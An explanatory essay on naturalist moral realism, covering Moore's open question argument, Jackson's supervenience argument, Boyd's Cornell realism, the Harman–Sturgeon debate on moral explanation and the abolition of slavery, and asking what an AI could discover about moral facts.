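# Naturalist moral realism and AI as an empirical moral inquirer

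## What it means to say that moral facts are natural facts

Moral naturalism is the view that moral facts are natural facts. On this view, the injustice of a law is part of the same natural world as inflation, malnutrition and blood pressure, and people can find out about it by broadly the same methods. The view belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and how anyone could know them, and it leaves open which acts are right. If moral facts are natural facts, an AI that becomes better than people at working out the natural facts about human lives might also become better at working out right and wrong. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what exactly the naturalist is claiming.

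### Realism and its rivals

Moral naturalism is a form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's beliefs or attitudes towards them. For a realist, "slavery is wrong" would be true even in a society where everybody approved of slavery. Not every philosopher includes that independence in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes the common core of realism as only the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them succeed. The stronger definition is the useful one here because it allows for moral discovery, in which an inquirer could find out that everybody had been wrong about something.

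Naturalists add that moral facts are natural facts, which three rival groups deny. Non-naturalists agree that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, but hold that these are facts of their own kind, which we typically know by intuition rather than science. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express attitudes such as approval and disapproval rather than report facts. Error theorists hold that moral sentences are attempts to report facts, but that they all fail because there are no moral facts.

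Natural facts are usually defined as the kind that scientific methods tell us about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006). But philosophers of science have never agreed on where science stops, and the entry calls the attempts at a definition "all a bit of a muddle." The lack of a clear definition matters for views like Russ Shafer-Landau's. He holds that natural facts entirely make up the moral facts, but he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks we come to know moral truths by intuition and by reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments about cases, moral principles and background theories to one another until they cohere. If he is right on both counts, better measurement of the world would not by itself improve anyone's grasp of moral principles, even though moral facts consist entirely of natural facts. The naturalist's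 claim about method therefore matters more to what an AI could discover than the claim about what moral facts consist of.

The basic argument for the view is that everything that exists is natural and moral facts exist, so moral facts are natural. Many philosophers find both premises attractive, and many also think that science is a more secure basis for moral knowledge than intuition.

### Supervenience

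A further premise in this debate is supervenience, the thesis that two situations alike in every natural respect must be alike in every moral respect. For example, two hospitals might have the same patients, waiting lists and admission rule, and the same history and consequences of using that rule. The rule could then be fair in one hospital and unfair in the other only if the hospitals differed in some other natural respect.

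Most philosophers, including many non-naturalists, accept supervenience, so it does not by itself settle whether moral facts are natural facts. Naturalists say they can explain it most easily, because if moral facts are natural facts, the moral facts cannot vary unless the natural ones do. Non-naturalists have answered that moral laws tie the two together. A few, including Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, deny strict supervenience and hold that moral principles are necessary only in some weaker sense.

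Frank Jackson has a more ambitious argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in full. He starts with a wrong act and calls the full set of its natural features N1. By supervenience, any act with exactly those features is also wrong. He does the same for every other possible wrong act, giving N2, N3 and so on, and joins them all with "or" into one enormous property, N. It is then necessarily true that an act is wrong if and only if it has N. Jackson adds the premise that properties which necessarily always occur together are the same property. It follows that wrongness is N, which is a natural property.

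Critics attack the added premise because having three angles and having three sides necessarily go together in a figure, yet seem to be two properties. They also doubt that an endless string of "ors" amounts to a natural property. Even if the argument works, it offers very little to someone who wants to find out what is wrong. N is a list of the natural descriptions of wrong acts, and to compile it one must already know which acts are wrong. An AI that could write out the complete natural description of every possible act would still need a way to tell which descriptions belong on the list.

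### The open question argument

For most of the twentieth century philosophers took naturalism to be a mistake, largely because of an argument that G. E. Moore gave in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Henry Sidgwick had already used a form of it in passing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes, but Moore put it at the centre of his ethics. In the version that philosophers now usually discuss, it runs like this:

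1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some description of a natural property, N. Pleasure is the standard candidate.
2. Then "this is N, but is it good?" is a closed question. Anybody who understands the words knows the answer, just as anybody who understands "triangle" knows whether a triangle has three sides.
3. But for any N we try, the question stays open. A person can grant that a drug gives pleasure, understand every word involved, and still wonder whether the pleasure is good.
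4. So "good" does not mean the same as N, whichever N we pick.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Moore also applied the test to a subtler proposal than the one about pleasure, namely that to be good is to be what we desire to desire. He pointed out that "is it good to desire to desire A?" is as intelligible as "is A good?", and that nobody who asks it has in mind the complicated question of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A. His own argument differed slightly from the version listed above. Shackel (2021) describes it as an argument by elimination, in which good must be complex, meaningless or simple, and Moore aimed to show that it is simple by ruling out the other two.

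The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. A person can know what "water" means and still wonder whether the stuff in the glass is H2O. That question is open by Moore's test, yet water is H2O. Philosophers call this a synthetic identity: two terms name one thing, and we learn that they do by investigation, not from the meanings of the words. So an open question is evidence that two expressions differ in meaning, but it does not show that they refer to different things. Moore's argument therefore does not rule out that goodness is what we desire to desire, or something far more complicated, even if we could not learn this from the meaning of "good".

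That reply establishes only a possibility. Chemists had samples of water to study before they knew its composition, and it is not obvious what would serve as the samples in ethics. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons have argued that the thought experiments that tie "water" to H2O do not tie moral words to a natural property in the same way, an objection reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism.

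Most philosophers do think that Moore's argument refutes the claim that some non-moral description gives the meaning of "good", but some disagree. William Frankena complained in 1939 that the argument begs the question, since somebody who sincerely believes that "good" means "pleasant" will not find it an open question whether pleasant things are good. Jackson and Stephen Finlay argue that a correct definition exists but is not obvious, so competent speakers could doubt it. Finlay adds that if there is one right analysis of "good", we should expect endless wrong ones, so the failure of many definitions is not evidence about whether the right one exists.

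These replies allow for a hidden definition, but they do not justify stipulating one. A developer might tell an AI system that "good" means high reported life satisfaction and have it measure life satisfaction across a billion people. The developer would learn a great deal about life satisfaction, but nothing about whether it is what makes a life good.

### Principles, and two kinds of naturalism

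Moral facts come in two sorts, and evidence bears on them differently. Suppose that a city charges every household the same fee for water and disconnects those who do not pay. "This policy is unjust" states a particular moral fact, if it is true. "A policy is unjust if it deprives some people of what they need to live in order to save others a little money" states a moral principle about what makes policies unjust. Once we accept the principle, we can reach the particular verdict by finding out how many households lost their water, how many people fell ill, and how much everyone else saved. An AI system with better data and causal models than the city council could answer these questions more accurately and correct the council's verdict on the policy.

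Counting disconnected households does not test the principle that directly. A principle can also hold without any instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on naturalism gives the example of genocide, which would be wrong even if nobody had ever committed it. The principle that genocide is wrong therefore cannot be a summary of observed cases. So one can be a naturalist about the injustice of a particular policy while holding that the principles behind such verdicts are not natural facts.

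Analytic naturalists hold that moral claims mean the same as certain claims, perhaps very complicated, that the sciences could make. Synthetic naturalists deny this but still hold that moral facts are natural facts. Both can agree that judging particular cases takes observation. Even if "good" simply meant "pleasurable", we would have to check whether a given holiday was good.

Analytic and synthetic naturalism differ over moral principles. If "good" means "pleasurable", then "whatever is pleasurable is good" is true by definition, and we learn it by reflecting on our own concepts. An AI might help with that as a lexicographer would, but its knowledge of medicine, economics and child development would be irrelevant. The study of human life can reveal something new about moral principles, as the study of water did about water, only if those principles are synthetic. Oddly, philosophers coined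 the name "naturalism" for the analytic version, in which we learn the principles of ethics by reflection rather than empirical study.

Being synthetic is not enough, though. Moore himself believed that there are true principles of the form "everything that is N is good", and he denied only that they are true by definition. Plenty of non-naturalists agree with him and say that we know such principles by intuition. So synthetic naturalists have a debt to pay: they must say what sort of observation would count for or against a moral principle. Cornell realists, for whom goodness is a cluster of human goods that tend to occur together, offer one account, and other naturalists offer quite different ones. (A separate complaint, the normativity objection, is that no fact about how the world is could be a fact about what we have reason to do.)

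A synthetic naturalist does not have to say, in non-moral words, which natural property goodness is. Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the Cornell realists, thought it was a good answer to say that the only natural property identical to goodness is goodness itself. The answer is coherent, since the other sciences need not have their own term for every natural property. But it would leave an engineer who wants to build a detector of goodness without a specification. The system would presumably have to learn to recognise goodness from the moral judgments people already make, and those judgments are part of what it is supposed to improve on.

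### How philosophers divide

Professional philosophers tend towards moral realism but disagree about which kind. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 62.07% of 1,719 respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.12% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). The table below shows how 1,024 respondents answered a more detailed question. They could endorse several views, so the left-hand column of figures counts some of them more than once.

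| View | Accept or lean towards | Chose this view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.64% | 28.13% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.56% | 24.22% |
| Constructivism (moral truths depend on the standpoint of agents) | 20.80% | 17.68% |
| Expressivism | 10.64% | 8.20% |
| Error theory | 5.27% | 3.91% |

The survey puts 17.87% under "other", which together with the right-hand column accounts for all the respondents.

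Naturalist realism thus leads by about five points, with under a third of respondents, but the sample calls for some caution. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers they invited, or 23%, completed the survey. Outside six English-speaking countries, they invited only people who publish in English. The detailed question was also one of sixty that they each assigned to a random sixth of respondents, about 300 people, so most of the answers to it came from respondents who chose to continue. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, since it is not clear to them that philosophy tends to converge on it. The figures are a reason to take naturalism seriously, but they provide hardly any evidence that it is true.

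### The question for an AI

If the synthetic naturalists are right and moral principles are open to investigation, an AI moral inquirer would need to discover relevant natural facts that we don't know and to tell which natural facts are the moral ones. It could have the first ability without the second. For example, it might trace the effects of a housing policy on children's health over thirty years far more accurately than any human researcher, yet be no better than we are at saying which of those effects make the policy unjust. The chemists who analysed water could already identify the liquid they were studying, whereas an AI might not be able to identify the moral facts among the natural facts it studies.

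## Cornell realism: goodness as a cluster of human goods

Cornell realism takes its name from the university where several of its founders worked or studied in the 1980s. Its proponents hold that moral properties are complex natural properties, which we know by their causes and effects and cannot define in non-moral words. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), the philosopher of science Richard Boyd gives the fullest account of what such a property might be. He suggests that goodness is a cluster of things human beings need, along with whatever makes those things tend to occur together. He claims only that this account is plausible enough to make moral realism a serious position, not that he has shown it to be true.

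### Clusters in biology and medicine

Some scientific kinds have a formula. Anything made of H2O is water, and nothing else is. Biological species have no such formula. Wolves tend to share a build, a digestive system and a way of hunting, but a three-legged wolf that hunts alone is still a wolf. Because wolves breed with one another, the same genes spread through the population, and these features go together often enough for biologists to rely on them.

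Boyd calls this a homeostatic cluster property, meaning that several features tend to occur together because underlying mechanisms sustain the combination. (Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature and chemistry steady.) The features may support one another, something else may sustain them all, or both. The combination must also have important effects.

Biologists have to find out which features and mechanisms belong to the cluster by studying wolves, not by thinking about the word "wolf", and they may change their minds. Some animals will have only half the features, and even complete knowledge might not settle whether they belong to the species. Boyd regards this vagueness as a virtue. New species emerge through intermediate populations, as Darwin observed, so a definition that sorted every animal neatly would hide how species arise. In later work, Boyd added that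 the features can change over time while the cluster remains the same, as happens when a species evolves.

Health has the same structure. Medical research sometimes shows that a person who seemed healthy is not, but it may not be able to settle whether someone with mild asthma and great stamina is healthier than someone with good lungs and a bad knee. Boyd says that if a statistical study of treatments forced us to rank such people anyway, we would look for a rule that did not favour any of the treatments. He thinks our worry about bias shows that we know the rule does not track a real division in nature.

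Slater (2015) reports in *Natural Kindness* that this account of natural kinds has been received enthusiastically, particularly by philosophers of biology who had recognized the failure of essentialism, the view that all members of a kind share an essence. The idea of a cluster property is therefore respectable outside ethics, but this doesn't settle whether goodness is such a property.

### The goods and what holds them together

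Boyd's cluster consists of things that satisfy important human needs. Some of these needs are physical or medical. He thinks the others probably include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic appreciation and expression, and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support each other. For example, somebody with friends may recover faster from an illness, and somebody in good health can take part in more activities with other people.

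Psychological and social mechanisms help keep the goods together. He says these probably include democratic government, mutual respect, relations between equals, shared customs and good manners, and easy access for everyone to schooling and information.

On this account, an act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it tends to foster the goods or to develop and sustain the mechanisms. A free clinic is good mostly in the first way, because it treats the sick. A public library does some of its good in the second way, by giving people information they can use to protect their health or independence. Courtesy is a good trait partly because it makes cooperation easier among people who do not much like each other.

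Boyd means the cluster to be social. His claim is that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's, and not merely that a person's friendships are good for that same person's health. He offers the account for goodness only. Obligation and justice, he says, derive from goodness, but he does not work out how. (He explains how the word "good" came to refer to this cluster by causal regulation, the theory that a moral word refers to whatever property causally governs its use over time.)

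### The comparison with health

Cornell realists think we detect goodness the way we detect health. Nobody observes health directly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Rosy cheeks and a spring in the step are signs of it, but a healthy person may lack both. Doctors rely on knowing what tends to produce health, such as food and the absence of disease, and what tends to result from it, such as energy and a long life. On the Cornell realists' view, pleasure and honesty tend to contribute to goodness, and human flourishing and political peace tend to result from it.

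Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a care home treats its residents well. Her work resembles that of a doctor whose patient claims to feel fine.

| Step | The doctor | The inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Look for signs | The patient has a good colour and walks briskly | The residents seem calm and few complain |
| Check the usual causes | Diet, sleep, exposure to infection | Whether residents choose their mealtimes, see friends and get honest answers |
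| Check the usual effects | Energy, quick recovery from colds | New friendships, residents who take up activities, families who trust the staff |
| Rule out a misleading sign | A thermometer shows that the colour comes from a fever | Medication records show that the calm comes from sedatives |
| Weigh the findings together | Knowledge of how the organs depend on one another | Knowledge of how health, friendship and control over one's life depend on one another |

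The parallel is close in the first four rows. An AI with the records of ten thousand care homes might well do these steps better than the inspector, since it could learn which signs tend to mislead.

The last row is harder. Suppose the home locks its doors at night, so fewer residents get lost but none can go out. An inspector who cares most about safety and one who cares most about control will interpret the same records differently. A sceptic might add that nobody has justified beliefs about what causes goodness or what goodness causes. Cornell realists reply that scientists rely on background beliefs too, and that in both science and ethics people justify theory and background beliefs together, by how well they cohere and fit the evidence. This reply shows that relying on background theory is not itself a fault. But doctors have earned trust in their theories by curing people whom nearly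 everyone could recognise as cured, and it is less clear what would count as similar success for an inspector.

### Why these realists call themselves non-reductive

Health is multiply realisable, which means that very different physical arrangements can amount to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of aliens who could be healthy even though their bodies are nothing like ours. In the same way, a kept promise and a nutritious meal are both good although they have hardly anything physical in common. A list of all the physical arrangements that amount to goodness might never end, and nobody could use it as a definition.

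That is one reason Cornell realists call their naturalism non-reductive. The label can mislead, because they do not think goodness is something added to the natural world. Nicholas Sturgeon wrote that his view is plainly reductionist in one sense, since it holds that moral facts are nothing but natural facts. He denied only that we must therefore be able to define moral expressions in a non-moral vocabulary and restate our moral explanations in it. David Brink's realism is similar. Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, summarizes it as the view that moral properties consist of other properties and supervene on them.

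Adams (2003) points out in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* that moral properties are also hard to define in Boyd's view because the causal role of each one involves other moral properties. For instance, we may need to mention that people who respect each other divide the work fairly to explain how mutual respect sustains cooperation.

Multiple realisability supports the non-reductive position less than it seems to. The promise and the meal differ physically, but both satisfy human needs, and "satisfies human needs" could be a good description in psychology. Boyd's account comes close to such a description. He would call it a natural definition, a synthetic identity that new evidence could revise.

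This is much more useful to somebody building an AI moral inquirer than Sturgeon's answer that goodness is identical only to goodness, because it supplies a provisional list of things to look for. But it does not supply a score to maximise. A system that raised measured friendship and recreation might not be doing any good, just as a clinic could use rouge to make its patients look healthier without improving their health.

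### What there would be to discover

Boyd takes the analogy with science very literally, and he also allows for inquirers unlike us. Most people recognise how others are faring through sympathy, by imagining themselves in the same situation, but he thinks some other "cognizing systems" might recognise this without sympathy, by applying a powerful theory of human psychology. An AI could be such a system, given the right data.

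To find out whether the goods really cluster, the AI would need separate measurements of each good, in the same people over many years and in many societies. A single score for life satisfaction would combine the goods and hide how they are connected. The AI would also need to see what happens to the other goods when an event such as a factory closing or a clinic opening changes one of them, since health, leisure and education might be correlated only because money buys all three. Because the cluster is social, it would also need data that link people to each other, to show whether one person's recovery from depression benefits her neighbours.

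Boyd's qualification that the goods support each other "in balance or moderation" creates a problem for any such test, because a defender could blame every conflict between goods on someone having too much of one. The researchers would therefore have to say in advance how much counts as moderate.

The second task is to find the mechanisms. An AI would need records of places that changed one mechanism while similar places did not, with the goods measured before and after. If a country extends free schooling to some provinces five years before the rest, comparing the two groups shows what education does for friendship, health and independence. Large mechanisms seldom allow such clean comparisons. Boyd looks to history for these, treating it as a series of naturally occurring social experiments. People could not have understood what democracy does for the other goods until there were some limited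 democracies, and he thinks only the insights from these let us see how morally peculiar slavery is.

He also wrote, in an essay drafted in 1982, that the first socialist societies were only beginning to provide the data needed to assess egalitarian practices. Many of those states also banned opposition parties and censored the press, so it is hard to tell what equality contributed. An AI might correct for more of these differences than a historian can, but it would still have only a couple of hundred countries to study and no direct evidence about arrangements nobody has tried.

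Finally, we may have left some goods out of the cluster. Boyd's example of a good discovered late is art, since people could explore their need for it only once some classes had the leisure to make and enjoy it. To look for other missing goods, an AI would need material that nobody had already sorted under the existing headings, such as diaries, interviews and medical notes from many cultures. It could search for people who have everything on the list but are still doing badly. It might find, for example, that they have no contact with animals or open country.

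Even then, clustering would not show whether contact with nature is a good in its own right or just a cause of good health. It also would not exclude things that are plainly bad. Contempt for outsiders might accompany, and even strengthen, warm friendship and eager cooperation inside a group. The requirement that members of the cluster satisfy important human needs excludes such contempt, but somebody has to judge which needs are important.

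Boyd could answer that doctors also began with a rough idea of health and improved it. That is a fair answer if our first ideas about the good were roughly right. Boyd thinks they were, and that this was hardly an accident, since evolution and basic psychology equip us to recognise many of our own and other people's needs. On this view, though, the AI is revising a list that people began using their own judgment.

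### Goods that conflict

The account needs the goods to fit together, but they often seem to conflict. A night curfew makes a city safer but takes away people's control over their evenings. Boyd answers that good moral practice resembles good car design. An engineer who pushes economy, performance, handling, comfort or durability too far can spoil the others. Good engineers balance these qualities and also invent things that allow more of all of them. A city might likewise find that street lighting and trustworthy police cut robberies without a curfew. Because the balance among the goods is itself part of the good, a policy that wrecked liberty for a slight gain in safety would count as bad.

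This works well for conflicts that arise from poor arrangements, and an AI that could predict the effects of lighting and policing might remove many of them. It helps much less once the city has made every improvement it can and still has to choose. Similarly, a sports car and a family car can be equally well engineered, and the choice between them depends on what the buyer wants, which engineering cannot determine.

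Boyd accepts that some moral questions have no answer, just as some animals belong to no definite species. He thinks such questions are common in philosophers' examples but rare in practice, because the goods are linked closely enough that people who weigh them differently usually reach the same verdict. He also believes that agreement on the non-moral facts would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement. He offers no data for this, and it could be false. In the curfew example, two councillors might accept the same forecast of robberies and lost evenings and still vote differently.

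The conflict between achievement and ease is less of a problem for Boyd. A surgeon who gives up most of her free time for ten years has an unbalanced life, but the cluster is social, so her training can be good because it benefits other people's health. This does not settle whether she has chosen well for herself. Boyd suspects that individual well-being is also a homeostatic cluster, but he does not develop the idea.

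Boyd considers what would follow if the conflicts went deeper. Human nature might allow two or more stable ways of combining the goods, each badly neglecting some of them, and no reform could merge these combinations. People raised in each kind of society would feel most strongly the needs it emphasized. Boyd concedes that this would refute moral realism as people ordinarily understand it, but he insists that each community's moral claims would still be about something real.

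An AI could describe both ways of life completely and still be unable to say which is better. Sharon Street makes a similar point against Boyd in a passage that appears in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026). She argues that no standard independent of both communities' attitudes decides whose sense of "good" is the right one. Timothy Williamson replies that both communities might still be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind. That may be true, but it is little help to someone who has to choose between the two ways of life.

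### A stable society that excludes some people

Imagine a city whose citizens have health, friendship, art and self-government, while bonded labourers grow the food and clean the streets. The labourers have enough to eat but cannot vote, study or leave. The city has lasted for two hundred years. Its citizens' goods cluster and support each other, and forced labour is one of the mechanisms that sustain them, because it gives the citizens leisure.

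Boyd could draw an answer from his account. His cluster concerns the needs of "people generally", so the labourers' unmet needs count against the city. He expects that meeting one person's needs will tend to help others, and he lists mutual respect and egalitarian relations among the mechanisms, so he would presumably predict that freeing the labourers would make the goods cluster more closely across the whole city. He can also explain why the citizens do not see this. He says that class interests often distort moral beliefs, and gives the divine right of kings as an example.

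An AI could test the prediction against the history of societies that ended forced labour, if the records covered the former masters as well as the people they had held. But suppose that freeing the labourers in this city would leave the citizens somewhat worse off. We would then need a way to compare the labourers' gain with the citizens' loss. Most people would free the labourers without hesitation, but they would be relying on a belief about justice, which is one of the notions Boyd does not derive. His discussion of rival moralities does not fill the gap, because it deals with societies that neglect certain goods rather than certain people.

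The phrase "people generally" raises a further difficulty. The citizens' goods seem to meet the conditions for a homeostatic cluster on their own, and an AI that searched the city's records for clusters would probably find that one first. Boyd is surely right that the labourers count too, but he builds this into his definition of the good rather than deriving it from evidence about which goods occur together. A Cornell realist might reply that the wider cluster explains more, because the labourers' unmet needs explain why the city has guards, informers and occasional revolts. That would be an empirical reason to include everyone, provided that the injustice itself, and not just the labourers' anger about it, helps explain these things.

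## Whether moral facts explain anything that happens

A moral explanation cites a moral fact to explain an event or belief, as when somebody says that the city has guards and revolts because its forced labour is unjust. Naturalists need some moral explanations to be good explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common view that we can investigate a fact empirically only if it can help causally explain our experiences. If injustice never affects what happens, neither an AI nor anybody else can use records of what happens to find out where injustice is.

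### Harman's challenge

Gilbert Harman gave the best-known reason for doubt in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of his book *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He first concedes that we can test moral principles against imagined cases. For example, the principle that a doctor should always save five people rather than one looks right until we imagine her killing a healthy patient for his organs. Harman also allows that there is moral observation in one sense. If you come across some children setting fire to a cat, you see that this is wrong without having to work it out.

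What interests him is why you have that thought. He compares you with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and immediately thinks that a proton has gone by. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody's judgment is evidence for a fact only if it is reasonable to assume that fact in explaining why they made the judgment.
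2. To explain the physicist's judgment, it is reasonable to assume that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail he saw.
3. To explain your judgment about the cat, we need to assume that the children are burning it and that your upbringing and psychology have given you a certain moral outlook. We don't need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong.
4. So the physicist's judgment is evidence about protons, but yours is not evidence about right and wrong.

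The first premise is plausible. If the physicist were so keen to find protons that he would have seen one in any smudge, nobody should trust his report of one.

Harman accepts that a principle such as "causing unnecessary suffering is wrong" might explain why it is wrong for the children to burn the cat, but he denies that it explains why you think so. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail explains the physicist's thought. If the children burn the cat precisely because it is wrong, Harman answers that their belief that it is wrong is enough to explain what they do. He doesn't think a comparison with mathematics helps either, because physicists need numbers to explain what they observe, even though nobody can see numbers, while he thinks nobody ever needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

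The third premise is at least as plausible for an AI as for a person. If a language model condemns cat-burning, its developers can point to the human writing and human ratings they trained it on. (Evolutionary explanations of moral belief put similar pressure on people's judgments.)

Harman does not conclude that there are no moral facts. He notes that hypotheses about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, yet we have plenty of evidence about the average American from studying particular ones. We might have evidence for moral facts in the same way if we could reduce them to facts of some other kind. Sinclair (2011) notes in *The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* that Harman's objection therefore applies only to certain non-reductive kinds of realism. Cornell realists have to answer it directly because they refuse to define moral words in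 non-moral ones.

### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

In "Moral Explanations" (1985), Nicholas Sturgeon proposed a test for whether moral facts explain anything that happens. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to why an event happened, the event would have happened even if the assumption had been false. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare shows how he applies this test to Hitler. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have ordered the exterminations, and we would not believe that he was depraved. His depravity is therefore relevant, because it helps explain what he did, and what he did explains our belief.

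The same argument applies to the cat. Burning it is presumably wrong because it is pointlessly cruel, so if the children had been doing nothing wrong, they would not have been torturing an animal. They might have been burning leaves instead, and you would not have thought they were doing anything wrong.

A sceptic will complain that this changes the wrong thing. She wants to imagine that Hitler did exactly what he did but was not depraved, and to point out that we would still condemn him. But if he was in fact depraved, supervenience rules this case out, since the two Hitlers would be alike in every natural respect. Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, and holds our ordinary moral views fixed while he varies the case. We do much the same in physics. The physicist would have thought "proton" whatever had made the trail, so the proton passes the test only if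 we hold fixed the theory that trails like this one come from protons.

This seems a fair defence, but it means the test shows only that if Hitler was depraved, his depravity made a difference. It gives someone who doubts that depravity exists no reason to believe in it.

Oliveira and Perrine, in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, trace another of Harman's objections to a 1986 paper. Harman argued that it isn't enough for our beliefs to depend on the moral facts, because we also need to know why they do. For example, when a tree falls on a car, its shadow usually falls there too. If the shadow had missed the car, the car would probably have been fine, but the shadow did not dent the roof. Depravity could likewise accompany the cause of our beliefs without causing them itself. Sturgeon replied that moral facts inherit their causal powers from the natural facts they supervene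 on. In the same way, your pain makes you stop running even though it depends entirely on what happens in your nerves.

### Whether the details do all the work

Even if depravity has effects, a historian may not need to mention it to explain what Hitler did. He hated Jews, held false beliefs about them, wanted power and felt little compassion. Once she has listed these and similar facts, it is hard to see what depravity would add. Leiter presses this point against Sturgeon and Brink in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* (2007, first published in 2001). He thinks the debate between Harman and Sturgeon focused too much on whether moral facts are relevant to explanations. A realist who infers that moral facts exist from what they explain needs them to be part of the best explanation, and Leiter sees no reason to think they are.

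Leiter also says this inference begs the question, since people who doubt that electrons are real reject arguments from "this is the best explanation" to "this exists". This objection is weaker because, as Sinclair points out, someone can doubt that there are moral facts while trusting such arguments everywhere else.

The usual answer to the first objection is that in other sciences, a list of details is often not the best explanation. Suppose very hot water cracks a glass jar. Certain molecules hit the glass hard enough to break it, but if they hadn't, others would have. Somebody who knew only about those molecules would not know that any water at that temperature would have cracked the jar. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call an explanation that cites the temperature a programme explanation. The temperature ensures that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough to break it, though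 it does not hit the glass itself.

David Brink makes the same point about South Africa under apartheid. Slightly different restrictions would have led to similar protests, so the protests are better explained by what all these possible sets of restrictions have in common than by a list of the ones actually in force. Brink calls this common feature "racial oppression", but when Sinclair quotes the passage, he changes the term to "injustice" to fit his discussion. The change matters because a sociologist could define racial oppression as laws that deny one race the freedoms of another, and use the term without taking a view on whether such laws are unjust. The example shows that a list of particular laws is too detailed, but it doesn't show that the more general explanation has to be a moral one.

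Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, argues that moral properties are indispensable to some explanations. He thinks no non-moral term could pick out everything that "unjust" does, so none could replace it in a law such as "injustice causes revolt". Liggins (2016), in *Grounding, explanation, and multiple realization in mathematics and ethics*, replies that we could give Jackson's enormous disjunction of natural descriptions a short name, say "G". That is true in principle, but the name would be no more useful to an investigator than the disjunction itself.

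Cornell realists also argue that moral terms help us predict new cases. We expect a runner in pain to stop, even if nobody has ever had exactly that pattern of nerve activity before, and we can similarly predict how a depraved person will behave in a situation nobody has seen. Oliveira and Perrine reply that good everyday explanations don't have the authority of scientific ones, because scientists define their terms carefully and check each other's explanations, and people who talk about depravity don't. This objection is reasonable, but researchers could address it by defining "unjust" in advance and testing how well it predicts what happens in many societies.

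### The injustice of slavery

Joshua Cohen applied the idea to a real historical case in *The arc of the moral universe* (1997), an essay that he first drafted for a symposium on moral realism. He claims that the injustice of slavery is part of the reason why it ended. As Michael Blake (2012) explains in reviewing *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, Cohen thinks slavery was unjust because it went against the slaves' material well-being, autonomy and dignity. The same facts made slavery difficult to keep going. Slaves resisted it, at great cost to their owners, and other people came to oppose it on moral grounds. (Peter Railton has a related account of social unrest.)

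A critic can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion. Slaves had every reason to resist something that hurt them so badly, whether or not it was unjust, just as convicted murderers try to get out of prison even if their punishment is just. So perhaps the slaves' interests explain their resistance, and "unjust" is only our verdict on how their owners treated them.

Cohen's explanation looks better for the free people who opposed slavery. Many of them had nothing to gain from abolition, and they did not campaign for murderers. Harman would say that the campaigners acted because they believed slavery was unjust, and that they believed this because of their religion and politics. A realist would have to show that they believed it partly because slavery really was unjust. It would be some evidence for this if people who learned more about how slaves lived were more likely to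 condemn slavery, whatever their church or party. An AI that could read every surviving letter, sermon and petition might be able to find out whether they were. Even if they were, a critic could say that the campaigners were responding to the slaves' suffering, and that the injustice added nothing to the explanation.

There is also a problem about timing. Slavery was unjust for thousands of years before anybody organised a national campaign against it, so its injustice can't by itself explain why the British campaign began when it did. Historians have offered several other explanations:

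- Christopher Brown emphasizes politics. In the interview Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the conditions for the group that formed in the late 1780s to fight the British slave trade. In the 1770s, Britain and America had each blamed the other for slavery.
- Eric Williams emphasized economics. He argued in the 1940s that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less valuable.
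- The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah emphasizes honour in his history of moral revolutions, which also covers duelling. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suggests that old moral arguments against duelling gained new force from changes in social class and public opinion.

None of these strictly contradicts Cohen. A dry summer helps explain a forest fire even though lightning explains when it started. But if injustice is a constant pressure that could have ended slavery in any century, it is hard to say what evidence would count against his claim.

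Sturgeon had used a version of the slavery example that is easier to test. According to the course notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), he discussed why opposition to slavery arose when and where it did. One answer, which he knew was controversial, is that slavery in British and French America was much worse than earlier kinds. Historians can check whether opposition was stronger where slavery was worse.

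The pressure may also have been rather weak. According to 80,000 Hours, which also interviewed him, Brown does not accept that abolition was bound to come as people grew richer and better educated. Blake thinks people are very good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just. His example is economic inequality in the United States, which he believes is unjust but which many of the people who lose by it still support. He doubts we can infer much about how long an institution will last from the fact that it is unjust.

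Blake adds that it isn't always clear when an institution has ended. After federal troops left the American South, the Jim Crow system brought back many of the features that had made slavery repugnant. A dataset that recorded only that slavery ended in 1865 would miss this. An AI would need year-by-year data on who could leave an employer, vote, or testify in court.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers can help show when the word "unjust" explains anything. Suppose researchers follow 400 regimes for ten years. A hundred of them have no serious injustice, and each of the other 300 is unjust in exactly one way.

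| Type of regime (100 of each) | Revolts in ten years |
|---|---|
| No serious injustice | 5 |
| Courts that discriminate against a minority | 20 |
| Seizure of farmland without payment | 20 |
| Forced labour | 20 |

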